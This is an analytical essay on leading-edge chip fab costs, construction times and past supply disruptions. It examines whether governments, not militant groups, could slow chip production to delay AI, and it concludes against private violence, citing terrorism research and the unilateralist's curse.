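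Tools cost about the same everywhere, but construction costs at least twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan. If the building makes up 20 to 40 percent of the cost of an American fab, building the same fab in Taiwan would save 10 to 20 percent of that cost. Labour is a small part of the total, yet it accounts for about half the difference in production costs, mainly because American wages are higher. TSMC can afford these costs. It expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four points later. That margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

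The workforce is also small for such a large investment. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona and expects the first three phases to need 6,000. Although TSMC had enough money, a shortage of people with the right skills delayed the first fab.

### How long construction takes elsewhere

VerWey analysed about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to production. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan averaged 642 and China 675. The table lists these averages, converted to months, alongside other estimates.

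| Measure | Taiwan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey: construction start to production, 2010s average | 21 months | 22 months | 30 months |
| McKinsey Global Institute: construction start to first production | 12–16 months | 12–16 months | 24 months or more |
| Semiconductor Digest: permits and design to first wafers | About 20 months (one large fab) | – | 38 months |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab: construction start to volume production | – | – | About 43 months |

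The rows measure different things, and VerWey's averages mix old and new processes, but the United States is slower in all three comparisons. VerWey partly blames environmental reviews and permits. McKinsey thinks permits add only a few months, because companies can get them while they build. It gives more weight to shorter working hours and to rules that force companies to choose slower, more expensive designs.

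Lack of practice may also matter. Companies built 55 fabs on new sites in the United States in the 1990s and 22 in the 2010s, while the number in China rose from 14 to 95. As TSMC has gained experience building abroad, it has cut the time from about six quarters to four or five, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026). Those times must cover only part of the process, since the same article reports that the first Arizona fab took up to three years to build.

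Wei told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, according to SemiWiki, an industry website. He says an entirely new process takes five to seven years to go from the start of development to high-volume production.

### Rock's law and the firms that left

Rock's law overestimated fab costs long before TSMC built in Arizona. *Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces a 2003 article in which Ross noted that, under the law, a fab should have cost $5 billion in the late 1990s and $10 billion by 2003. The actual price was about $2 billion in both periods, because chipmakers had found ways to get more out of each fab. For instance, a fab's wafer throughput rose from 20 an hour in the early 1990s to between 40 and 50 in 2003. Costs have risen faster since then, but the price of the Texas fab still fits a doubling every seven years or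 so, rather than the four years Rock's law predicts.

Fabs have become cheaper relative to TSMC's revenue. In 2010 a $5 billion fab would have cost more than a third of the company's $14 billion revenue. In 2026 TSMC should take in about $176 billion if its fourth quarter matches the forecast in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), so the Texas fab would cost 13 percent of one year's revenue. Branwen wondered how financially robust chipmakers would be after costs had doubled once or twice more. Costs have since doubled about twice, and TSMC can pay for several fabs at once. The same price is a much greater obstacle for a company with no chip revenue yet.

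A fab costs nearly as much to own when half empty as when full, so the cost per chip depends heavily on volume and yield. TSMC originally planned to spend $12 billion in Arizona on capacity for 20,000 wafers a month. To recover that sum over five years of full production, the owner would need $10,000 from each wafer for the investment alone. With 60 large AI processors on a wafer and a yield of 45 percent, the investment adds about $370 to the cost of each working processor. For a newcomer with half as many orders and a yield of 20 percent, it adds about $1,670. The newcomer can improve its yield only by making more wafers, but customers have little reason to order them at that price.

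Entering late makes this worse. The first companies to offer a new process can charge high prices, according to McKinsey. By the time a later entrant opens its fab, the leaders have had years to improve their yields and have paid off much of their equipment, so they can sell the same chips for less. Even TSMC earns lower margins on a new process at first. It expects the 2-nanometre process to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026. TSMC can cover the difference with profits from older processes, which a new company doesn't have.

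Most chipmakers stopped trying to keep up. The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from about twenty at 130 nanometres to five at 22 or 20, and today there are three: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. In 2017 the chief executive of GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, estimated that a fab for 7-nanometre chips would cost $10 billion to $12 billion and one for 5-nanometre chips $14 billion to $18 billion. The company gave up its 7-nanometre process the next year.

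### Who makes the chips, the memory and the packages

TSMC and Samsung run the only foundries that make leading-edge chips at scale, according to McKinsey. Intel makes such chips mainly for its own products. In 2021, Taiwan had 92 percent of leading-edge production at "pure-play" foundries, which only make other firms' designs, according to VerWey. The figure leaves out Samsung and Intel, so it overstates Taiwan's share of all leading-edge chips.

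TSMC's production will become less concentrated in Taiwan. According to Hartware, fabs elsewhere could have about 20 percent of its total capacity by 2028, and Arizona could have about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below by 2030. The City of Phoenix also gives 30 percent, but for when all the fabs TSMC has announced are complete. If some of them are late, Taiwan's share will stay higher for longer.

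Of the three main makers of HBM, SK Hynix (the largest supplier in 2025) and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American. Memory was still scarce in mid-2026, when Wei told investors he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin and warned that rising component prices were hurting sales of consumer electronics. Memory makers also compete for space in TSMC's fabs. TSMC lists HBM base dies, the chips at the bottom of each memory stack, among the products driving demand for its 3-nanometre process.

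Advanced packaging for AI chips depends heavily on TSMC and Taiwan. TSMC plans to build its first American plants for this step, but for now its advanced packaging is in Asia. In July 2026 Wei said that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's competing technology, EMIB-T, because it would let customers buy more of TSMC's wafers. TSMC has allocated 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 investment to packaging, testing, photomasks and related work. In October it reported that demand for its CoWoS packaging was still strong.

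### Could another company catch up?

Samsung has the best starting position because it already runs a leading-edge foundry and its memory business is earning large profits that it could invest there. Intel has strong support from the US government. Wei told analysts that such money helps, but that customers choose a foundry for its technology, its manufacturing and their trust in it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Intel itself remains a TSMC customer. Intel is attracting the most interest in packaging, a part of TSMC's business that needs much less investment than a new fab.

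Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government backing, has a harder task because it aims to begin mass production at 2 nanometres in 2027 without having made any earlier generation in volume. By then, TSMC will have almost two years of experience with its own 2-nanometre process, and it expects to double its yearly 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. Rapidus will have to improve its yields while it looks for customers, with no income from older fabs to cover its losses.

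The largest new project of 2026 is Terafab, a complex in Texas where Elon Musk wants Tesla and SpaceX to build and operate their own chip factories. The two companies need many chips themselves, which would make it easier to find orders. However, TSMC confirmed in October that it was discussing whether to use part of the site. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any plant it used there, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), a report on the company's October earnings call. If the companies agree, TSMC, which already leads the market, would make some of Terafab's chips.

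None of these efforts is likely to change the ranking before about 2030. ASML plans to expand production of EUV machines in 2028, which will make it easier for TSMC's competitors to get them, but they will still need years to build a fab and learn to run it. A fourth leading-edge producer is quite possible, since both Rapidus and Terafab have wealthy backers. The number of leading-edge producers would return to the twenty of the 130-nanometre era only if fabs became cheap again, and there is no sign of that in the Arizona figures.

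### What lead times mean for a regulator

If a company decides at the end of 2026 to build a new fab, Wei's estimates imply full production around 2030 or 2031. A government that limited output at existing fabs would have several years before new ones elsewhere could replace the lost output. High prices would not shorten this delay much. TSMC has had strong reasons to hurry in Arizona, and it still expects more than two years between completing its second building and reaching volume production.

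Companies can raise output faster at existing sites. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips and getting more wafers from its current equipment. It also has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide, according to Zhang. A rule that only banned new fabs would have little effect until those projects were complete, probably near the end of the decade. To act sooner, a regulator would have to limit tool deliveries or the number of wafers fabs may process. Finished buildings waiting for tools, as the second Arizona fab was, would be an obvious place to limit deliveries.

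A regulator would also have little trouble finding a new leading-edge fab. The Phoenix site began with 1,129 acres, and a modern fab can use about five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. A single EUV machine travels in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to VerWey. Thousands of construction workers and dozens of suppliers would know about the project. But an outside observer could not easily tell which process a fab was using or how many AI chips it made. Someone would have to check the tools and production records, especially where a company was upgrading an existing plant.

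Subsidies are gradually changing which governments have these fabs on their territory. The United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans when the company planned to invest $65 billion in Arizona, so the grants covered about a tenth of the investment. Germany is paying roughly half the cost of a TSMC joint venture that will make older types of chip. In McKinsey's model, support on that scale reduces the cost of a German wafer from about $4,000 to $3,000, close to the cost in Taiwan. TSMC has told Texas officials that its decision on whether to build there will depend partly on a property tax reduction. Political pressure also plays a part. Trump has pushed Taiwan to move production to the United States, but TSMC attributes its latest expansion to demand from American customers.

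TSMC's second fab in Japan will begin 3-nanometre production in 2028, at a planned 15,000 wafers a month, according to Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026). Japan had originally expected the fab to use only older processes. A regulator would still deal mostly with TSMC, but in more countries. The American government will be able to inspect or restrict the Arizona fabs under its own laws, without asking Taiwan. A worldwide limit on production, however, will need the agreement of more governments, each of which will have paid to attract the fabs it would be asked to restrain.

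## What accidents and floods did to chip and disk supply

None of the accidents below forced a chipmaker to build a new fab, which takes years. They show how long a loss of output lasts when the owner can repair the plant and competitors keep working. Branwen used several of them in *Slowing Moore's Law* to argue that progress in computing is fragile. They support his argument fairly well for hard disks but only weakly for memory chips.

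| Event | Output lost | Effect on prices | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 fire, resin plant in Japan | More than half the world's supply of one resin | Some memory prices doubled | Over 4 months |
| 2010 stoppage, flash-memory plant in Japan | At most 5 to 7.5% of world shipments for two or three months (forecasts) | Up 3–11%, then slightly down | 2 days for the plant, up to 3 months for shipments |
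| 2011 floods, disk factories in Thailand | About a fifth of world capacity | Average up 28% | 11 months for output, about 2 years for prices |
| 2019 stoppage, same flash-memory plant | 3% of the year's world output | Slower fall, then a rebound | 4 to 6 weeks |
| 2024 earthquake, Taiwan | About 1% of a quarter's DRAM | Very little | 3 to 5 days |

### The resin fire of 1993

On 4 July 1993 a fire closed a Sumitomo Chemical plant that made more than half of the world's supply of an epoxy resin for chip housings. The company had a one-month stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993). Buyers rushed to secure memory chips. Distributors were soon asking $65 to $72 for a memory module that had cost $33, according to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, which said the increase looked more like panic than shortage. Other resin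 makers had plenty of spare capacity, and the large computer manufacturers held big stocks of chips.

Early estimates put the closure at six months or more, but the plant reopened after a little over four. The American chip industry's trade association announced that the shortage would not happen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*. The price spike therefore mostly reflected buyers' fear of a shortage.

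Memory nevertheless stayed scarce until the end of 1995, and Branwen suspected that the fire had long-lasting effects. Jim Handy, an analyst he quotes, disagreed. Handy said that a memory shortage was already developing and that the fire brought it forward. He said the industry identified substitutes for the resin within a week, and that other factors made the shortage last.

### Two stoppages at one flash-memory plant

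Toshiba's site at Yokkaichi in Japan makes about a third of the world's flash memory, which stores data in phones and memory cards. Charette reported in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that production stopped in part of the site on 8 December 2010 and was close to normal two days later. Toshiba warned that its shipments could fall by as much as 20 percent through February. The research firm iSuppli calculated that a 20 percent drop would cut world shipments by 7.5 percent over the same period. TrendForce's *1H’Dec. mainstream MLC NAND Flash contract price rebounded 3-11%* (2010) put the loss at no more than 5 percent of the next quarter's supply. The price increase in its title came from customers buying early.

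The 20 and 7.5 percent figures were forecasts, though Branwen reported them as actual losses, and an analyst in the newspaper article he quotes called Toshiba's estimate a worst case. In the first quarter of 2011, world flash shipments, measured in bits, grew by about 13 percent and the average price fell by about 3 percent, according to DRAMeXchange's *1Q11 Sales Ranking of Branded NAND Flash Makers* (2011). Toshiba's own flash revenue rose 13.9 percent, according to StorageNewsletter's *NAND Flash Race Heats Up in 1Q11* (2011). Shipments might have grown faster without the stoppage, but the loss was too small to stop them from growing.

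The stoppage of 15 June 2019 was more serious and affected five fabs. Western Digital (2019), Toshiba's partner at the site, expected to lose about 6 exabytes (6 billion gigabytes) of flash. Toshiba's lines were back to normal by mid-July, and most of Western Digital's were by the end of the month.

*Slowing Moore's Law* estimates the loss at about 16 percent of world flash output for the quarter. That number comes from *Toshiba & WD NAND Production Hit By Power Outage*, a news article that assumed the site made a third of the world's flash and had lost half of its production for the quarter. TrendForce's *Fall in Prices Offset Bit Shipment Growth* (2019) estimated that world output for the year would be 3 percent lower than expected. Three percent of a year's output is 12 percent of an average quarter's, so the 16 percent estimate was somewhat high but not unreasonable.

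Even so, world flash shipments rose by nearly 15 percent in the third quarter, according to TrendForce's *3Q19 NAND Flash Revenue Grows 10% amidst Resurging Pre-Peak Season Demand* (2019), which also reported that Western Digital had lowered its loss estimate to 4 exabytes. Suppliers had begun the summer with large unsold stocks. Contract prices kept falling, though more slowly, and rebounded only in the fourth quarter, months after the lines had restarted. An analysis reposted by TechPowerUp attributed the rebound to the June stoppage. Toshiba's memory business, by then renamed Kioxia, was affected for longer. TrendForce expected it to regain its market share only after a new fab opened in 2020.

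### The Thai floods

In the first half of 2011 Thailand made 40 to 45 percent of the world's hard disks. Floods that autumn directly affected nearly half of that capacity, according to CDRinfo's *Thai Floods Expected To Hurt PCs In 2012*, so the floods hit about a fifth of the world's capacity. The supply chain held 28 days' worth of finished disks, but an executive quoted in eWeek's *Thailand Flooding Could Impact Global HDD Production Until Spring 2012* expected production to stop for at least 56 days.

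Disk shipments fell 29 percent in the fourth quarter (Eddy, *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods*, 2012). The average price of a disk rose from $51 to $66 (Evertiq, *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014*, 2012). Shoppers without long-term contracts paid far more. In *1TB Hard Drive Prices up 180% in a Month*, the blogger mrb recorded the increase at one online store.

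Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December 2011, but other plants stayed closed until March 2012. The industry's output recovered by September, eleven months after the floods, but prices took longer to return to normal.

### Branwen's disk-price calculation

Branwen estimated the setback from the price of a disk he had bought himself. In March 2011 he paid $51 for a 1.5-terabyte disk, one of the cheapest then on sale. He assumed that the price of storage halves every twelve months, a pattern known as Kryder's law, so the same capacity should have cost about $25 in March 2012. It cost about $100. At one halving a year, the price would take two years to fall from $100 to $25, so he concluded that the floods had set disk progress back by two years.

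The answer depends heavily on how fast prices are assumed to fall. Backblaze, an online backup company that buys disks in bulk, saw its cost per gigabyte fall by 45 percent between January 2009 and January 2011, or about 26 percent a year. At that rate, Branwen's disk should have cost $38 in March 2012, and the fall from $100 to $38 would take more than three years. But Branwen's starting price was an unusually good bargain, which exaggerates the increase.

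Backblaze's records are a better basis for the estimate. The company paid 4 cents a gigabyte in September 2011, as much as 6 cents after the floods, and 4 cents again only in September 2013. It had lost two years of price declines, which matches Branwen's figure.

His forecasts did worse. By August 2012 a three-terabyte disk cost $150, or 20 gigabytes per dollar, and he assumed that prices would again halve every year. The table compares his forecasts with the actual figures and with a projection from the same starting point at Backblaze's pre-flood rate.

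| Gigabytes per dollar | Branwen's forecast | At Backblaze's earlier rate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 27 | 23 |
| March 2014 | 54 | 32 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 36 | 33 |

Most of his error came from assuming that storage prices would halve every year, which was too fast for Backblaze even before the floods. He was right on the more important point, that no period of unusually fast price cuts would bring prices back to their old trend. In August 2014 a dollar bought only slightly more storage than it had when he bought his disk in March 2011.

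### Floods or mergers?

Branwen attributed the lasting high prices to mergers, which had reduced scores of disk makers to three. The mergers had concentrated the factories, which made the floods more damaging, and had left the remaining makers with less need to undercut one another. Backblaze suggested that prices also stayed high because the two largest makers, Seagate and Western Digital, were busy absorbing companies they had bought, and because customers were moving from desktop computers to tablets.

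The timing suggests these other causes mattered. Output had recovered by September 2012, but Backblaze's costs took another year to return to their old level, and the loss of factories cannot explain that extra year. The slower trend also continued long afterwards, with Backblaze's cost per gigabyte falling by only 26 percent between January 2015 and January 2017. The floods clearly caused the jump in prices, but two years is probably closer to an upper limit for the delay they alone caused.

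Branwen anticipated part of this objection in a footnote. iSuppli had blamed the slow recovery partly on long-term contracts and consolidation. He replied that an outsider can't know before a disruption which peculiarities of an industry will matter. Processors had long-term contracts and a dominant manufacturer too. His reply is now stronger for leading-edge chips, because only three companies make them. If weak competition kept disks expensive after the factories reopened, it could do the same for processors.

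### The 2024 earthquake and leading-edge chips

The best evidence on leading-edge logic chips (processors rather than memory) comes from Taiwan, which had its largest earthquake in 25 years on 3 April 2024. More than 70 percent of TSMC's tools were working again within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day, according to TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). At TSMC's newest fabs, more than 80 percent were working within ten hours, according to DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. TSMC scrapped some unfinished wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter.

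Two weeks after the earthquake, TSMC forecast second-quarter revenue of $19.6 billion to $20.4 billion. Its actual revenue was $20.82 billion (TSMC, 2024). Its net loss from the earthquake was about NT$3 billion ($92 million), less than half a percent of the quarter's revenue. Earthquakes in January 2025 cost it NT$5.3 billion.

Nvidia's chips were in production at a TSMC site in southern Taiwan, where some tools stopped briefly for inspection after the earthquake. TrendForce expected little effect on supply of the chips, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan earthquake spares DRAM and foundry production*. Makers of DRAM, the working memory in computers, were fully operating again by 8 April. TrendForce's *DRAM Manufacturers Gradually Resume Production* (2024) estimated their loss at about 1 percent of the quarter's output and expected any price increases to fade quickly. Micron made most of its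 HBM in Japan, where production continued normally.

This case is good evidence about the effects of three-day interruptions but almost no evidence about three-month ones. The only comparisons for longer losses are memory and disks, which are easier to replace than processors. A phone maker can often use Samsung's flash memory instead of Toshiba's, but Nvidia cannot simply move its order to Samsung, because its designs fit only TSMC's process. A loss of 10 percent of world output would therefore hurt some buyers of processors much more than others.

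A fire at a Philips chip plant in New Mexico also disrupted the mobile phone industry in 2000. Philips told its customers to expect a delay of about a week, but the delay lasted weeks or months. Nokia acted as soon as it understood that the delay would be longer. Ericsson had no alternative plan and lost around half a billion dollars, according to an account by MIT professor Yossi Sheffi that *Slowing Moore's Law* cites.

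The effect of a stoppage also depends on how much supply the market already has. TrendForce had expected an oversupply of flash before the 2010 stoppage, and suppliers had excess stock in 2019. In 2026, by contrast, the HBM and advanced packaging that AI chips need are both in short supply. A stoppage of a few weeks would now raise prices more than the Japanese stoppages did, and TSMC would have little spare capacity to make up the lost wafers.

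Even if manufacturers never make up the lost production, a short interruption matters less as time passes because the industry is growing so fast. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would normally multiply by 2.5 every year, but all production stopped for a month and then resumed its previous growth. When production resumed, the stock would be a month behind. A year later, the missing chips would be about 3 percent of the total, or roughly 12 days of growth.

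The chip industry absorbed all its short losses within weeks or months. The earthquake affected many plants but only for days, and the resin plant was closed for months but had competitors with spare capacity. Only the floods had effects that lasted for years, because they removed a large share of production for longer than stocks could cover and the remaining factories could not replace it. A loss of leading-edge chip production would have a lasting effect only if it was too wide for other fabs to cover, as it might be in a war over Taiwan, or if it lasted much longer than any of these stoppages. A regulation could last that long without damaging anything, provided governments kept enforcing it.

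## Why the argument names states and not private groups

Governments can keep rules on technology in force for decades. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran a joint committee, CoCom, that restricted sales of advanced goods to the Soviet bloc. A private group has no authority to make such rules and no means of enforcing them. Branwen's argument requires that states have enough power over fabs to slow chipmaking and that militant groups do not. The first claim is true only of several states acting together. The second has held up well, although some of his reasons for it are now less convincing than others.

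### The powers that states hold

A government can refuse permits for a new fab or attach conditions to them. It can inspect the fabs on its territory, demand their production records, tax their output or stop subsidising them. If its companies make chipmaking tools, it can forbid them from selling machines to a particular buyer, supplying spare parts or sending technicians. These powers are divided among different governments.

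| Government | What it has authority over | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's headquarters, most of its fabs and its advanced packaging | Permits, limits on output, inspection |
| United States | Nvidia and other designers, design software, many toolmakers, fabs in Arizona and elsewhere | Export licences for chips, tools, software and servicing; permits; subsidies |
| Netherlands | ASML | Export licences for lithography machines, parts and servicing |
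| Japan | Makers of tools, wafers and chemicals; new fabs | Export licences, permits, subsidies |
| South Korea | Samsung and SK Hynix | Permits and limits on output, especially of memory |
| China | SMIC and other domestic fabs, some raw materials | Permits, subsidies, export limits on materials |

The United States has the widest reach, but it cannot refuse a building permit in Taiwan. The Dutch government could stop all sales of EUV machines, which would hold back new leading-edge fabs, but existing ones would keep producing. China can influence a worldwide limit mainly by refusing to join it.

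*Slowing Moore's Law* uses nuclear weapons to show that states can hold back a technology for a long time. In 1960 John F. Kennedy predicted that "ten, fifteen, twenty" countries might have them by 1964, but only nine have them today. Branwen concluded that states can suppress the newest version of a technology more easily than an old one. North Korea has built some bombs, he wrote, but to keep up a Moore's law of nuclear weapons it would have to double their number or power every 18 months, which would soon bankrupt it. A country that defied a limit on chips would face the same problem. The comparison understates the difficulty of limiting chips in one respect, because every country wants better chips, including the many that can do without nuclear weapons.

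States are also better at restraining chipmakers than at replacing them. Branwen quotes a 2003 paper by the US senator Joseph Lieberman, who thought a government-owned leading-edge fab would be expensive and fall behind within a generation or two. A government that drives its chipmakers away may therefore be unable to make the chips itself, so it has reason to use its powers cautiously.

### Branwen's case against private violence

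Branwen concluded that a small militant group could not achieve what regulation could. He thought companies could protect fabs from such groups easily and at trivial cost. The largest protective investment he considered was about $420 million, or 2 percent of the price of a $20 billion fab. He also thought that if companies had neglected some precaution, they would all pay for it after the first attack.

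He also regarded militant groups as dysfunctional. They change their ideology, refuse compromises and fail to claim responsibility for their own attacks, and their members seem to join mainly for companionship. He argued that a group trying to delay AI would fare worse, because its cause was so abstract that even well-informed people disagreed about whether AI was possible this century. Violent environmentalists, who could point to well-documented damage, had still achieved little beyond petty arson and vandalism.

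Governments would suppress such a group, as they suppressed al-Qaida's central organisation in the 2000s. The groups that survive tend to depend on local grievances, which confines them to one country and its neighbours. The chip industry, however, can rebuild elsewhere and add capacity at existing fabs. Finally, success would mean only that chips stopped getting faster, and a movement cannot recruit devoted followers with that goal.

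The point about rebuilding fits the record of accidents, after which owners repaired their plants and competitors kept working. The point about recruitment is weaker now. Branwen wrote that only "geeks" understood or cared about the dangers of AI, which is no longer true, so an extremist today could find more sympathisers. But wider concern has also created lawful ways to act that hardly existed in 2012, and an attack would turn the public and the police against everyone who uses them.

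### How often terrorism succeeds

Branwen put militant groups' rate of victory below 10 percent. The political scientist Abrahms (2006) found a similar figure when he studied the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He compared 42 of their stated aims with what had happened and found that they had achieved three, or 7 percent. Hezbollah achieved two of the three by forcing foreign peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli troops out of the south of the country in 2000. The groups had been active since 1978 on average, so most had had plenty of time to achieve their aims. Those that attacked civilian targets more often than military ones consistently failed, whatever their aims.

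Abrahms was arguing against the more pessimistic view of Robert Pape, who had linked six of eleven suicide campaigns to significant policy changes by the targeted governments. Abrahms objected that ten of the eleven campaigns had been against the same three countries, and that Pape had counted small gains as victories. For example, Pape treated Israel's limited withdrawals of 1994 as two Palestinian successes, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 percent in the same period. Abrahms himself left out intermediate gains such as publicity, though he agreed that terrorism often brings them. In a later article, Abrahms (2012) recounts how scholarly opinion has swung from one side to the other and back.

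Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of RAND, a research organisation, conducted a larger survey. RAND's summary of their work, *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), reports that 648 terrorist groups were active at some time between 1968 and 2006, and that 268 of them ended.

| How the 268 groups ended | Share |
|---|---|
| Political settlement | 43% |
| Policing and intelligence work | 40% |
| Victory | 10% |
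| Military force | 7% |

Ten percent of 268 is about 27 groups, or 4 percent of all 648. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely did. A group that makes peace may also get part of what it wanted, but the groups that settled mostly had narrow aims that their own government could grant. A worldwide limit on chips is a very broad aim that no single government could grant.

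A low success rate doesn't by itself show that terrorism is a poor tactic, since rebels who avoid it usually lose too. Fortna (2015), in *Do Terrorists Win?*, criticized earlier studies for overlooking this, and compared civil wars in which rebels used terrorism with those in which they did not. The wars with terrorism lasted longer, and the rebels who used it were less likely to achieve their political aims, so her better method supports Abrahms's conclusion.

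The evidence on the other side comes mainly from Thomas (2014). In *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, she argued that researchers had looked only at concessions and overlooked whether terrorism wins a group a place in negotiations. Using monthly data on African civil wars from 1989 to 2010, she found that groups that committed more terrorism were more likely to get talks and received more concessions, although PBS's *Don't negotiate with terrorists, study says* (2014) describes the finding as a correlation. A government at war with an organised rebel force has reasons to bargain that it would not have with a small clandestine group. In her summary, *Actually sometimes terrorism does work*, Thomas writes that war provides the context in which terrorism can work.

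*Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters* (Coe, Schram and Yoo, 2024) presents a newer theoretical model in which a terrorist group's supporters can gain even when the group itself loses, because a government may make concessions to win them away from it. The model requires a population willing to give the group resources. It fits a national or ethnic conflict far better than a dispute over computer chips, in which people who want stricter rules can campaign for them openly.

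None of these studies examines attacks on a technology, but they cover most of the known ways in which terrorism might achieve its aims. Those ways depend on large numbers of people, a war or broad support. A group trying to delay AI would almost certainly have none of these.

### The unilateralist's curse

Branwen's remaining reason is that the people who turn to violence are the most likely to have made a large mistake about the danger. Violence is a last resort, so they will be the people who think the danger most pressing. He compared this to the winner's curse in auctions. When many people bid for something of uncertain value, the winner has usually overestimated it. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the other bidders all thought it was worth less.

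Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out the idea for people who want to serve the common good. Suppose that any one of N people could take some action by themselves. Each estimates its value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that at least one of them acts is

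P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone makes the mistake 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent. The harm arises because the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

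The paper recommends that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing their information and reasoning, or by requiring a much higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, four people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 1, rather than 0. People can also defer to a vote or to existing laws, which rules out private violence whatever a person believes about AI. Someone who concludes that violence is justified, when many others with the same information have concluded the opposite, therefore has strong reason to suspect an error, though the argument doesn't show that the dangers of AI are small.

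Bostrom and colleagues admit that a good deal of progress came from people who defied their peers, which is awkward for their principle. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of those with access to them presumably thought that he should not. They add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, such as a landowner's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on their admission. The objection has some force for leaks and unpopular research, but little for violence, which harms people who have had no chance to object.

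The curse also applies to states, which Branwen did not consider. Bostrom and colleagues note that if each nation follows only its own laws, the most optimistic nation can act for everyone. The same mathematics applies when any member of a group can spoil a good plan by refusing to join. If five governments each had to agree to a chip limit with a true value of +1, and their errors were independent, at least one would wrongly refuse 58 percent of the time. Real governments can negotiate and share evidence, which makes a wrong refusal less likely, but they also have selfish reasons to refuse, which the model leaves out.

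### Drones and AI-aided cyberattack

New technology mainly affects Branwen's claim that protection is easy and cheap. He acknowledged a forecast that drones would make small groups more equal to armies, but suspected that they would make no difference or even favour the stronger side. He added that governments and companies would own far more drones, and better ones. Both predictions were partly right. Armed groups in several wars now use cheap drones, but armies use many more.

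AI systems can now do some of the work that once took a skilled hacker, so more people could attempt a cyberattack on a chip factory. Defenders have the same systems, and TSMC earns enough to use them thoroughly. TSMC lost a few days of production at some fabs to a malware infection in 2018, but that infection was an accident, so it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

A small group is therefore probably more able to interrupt chip production than it was in 2012, which is a good reason for chipmakers and governments to spend more on security. A limit, however, has to last for years while companies try to restore production and police look for those responsible. Drones and software do not help a group write a rule, inspect a fab or persuade a second country to join.

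### What private groups can do lawfully

Private groups have a good deal of influence on what states decide. Chipmakers and toolmakers lobby over proposed controls, and they know more about production than the officials who draft the rules. A company choosing where to build a fab can bargain with governments over subsidies and taxes. Employees have some power because their skills are scarce. In 2018, protests by Google's staff led the company not to renew a contract to provide AI to the US military.

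Campaigners can matter too. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker on a movement against nuclear weapons that drew millions of people to demonstrations and petitions and included public figures such as Bertrand Russell and Linus Pauling. Pinker credits the movement with helping to push the United States and the Soviet Union towards a moratorium on atmospheric tests and then a ban. It worked by changing what those governments were willing to do.

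Private groups can sometimes restrain a technology without a government. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists agreed on safety guidelines. There are fewer leading chipmakers than there were microbiologists in that group, which could make an agreement easier, but the chipmakers are competitors with tens of billions of dollars invested. If TSMC, Samsung and Intel agreed to make fewer chips, competition authorities would probably treat them as a cartel, so they would need governments to permit the agreement. If only one of them cut its output, it would mostly lose customers to the other two.

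Smugglers can weaken a control, but they cannot impose one. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips have reached China illegally, but smugglers still depend on chips that somebody else has made. Branwen looked at several black markets and found no model for a secret leading-edge fab. Illegal drugs come from small laboratories that use old and fairly simple methods. Counterfeit electronics come largely from legitimate factories, some of which run extra shifts, or from factories that local officials tolerate. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, tried to make 1,000 assault rifles and produced one working prototype. A hidden chip industry on any useful scale would need a state to shelter it, so this kind of evasion also depends on what governments permit.

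### War over Taiwan

States can also use force on a scale that private groups cannot. A war over Taiwan is the most likely way for force to reduce the world's supply of advanced chips. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Branwen mentioned the danger in 2012. A war or blockade could cut the supply of new AI chips far more sharply than any export control has, because most leading-edge production and advanced packaging are still in Taiwan.

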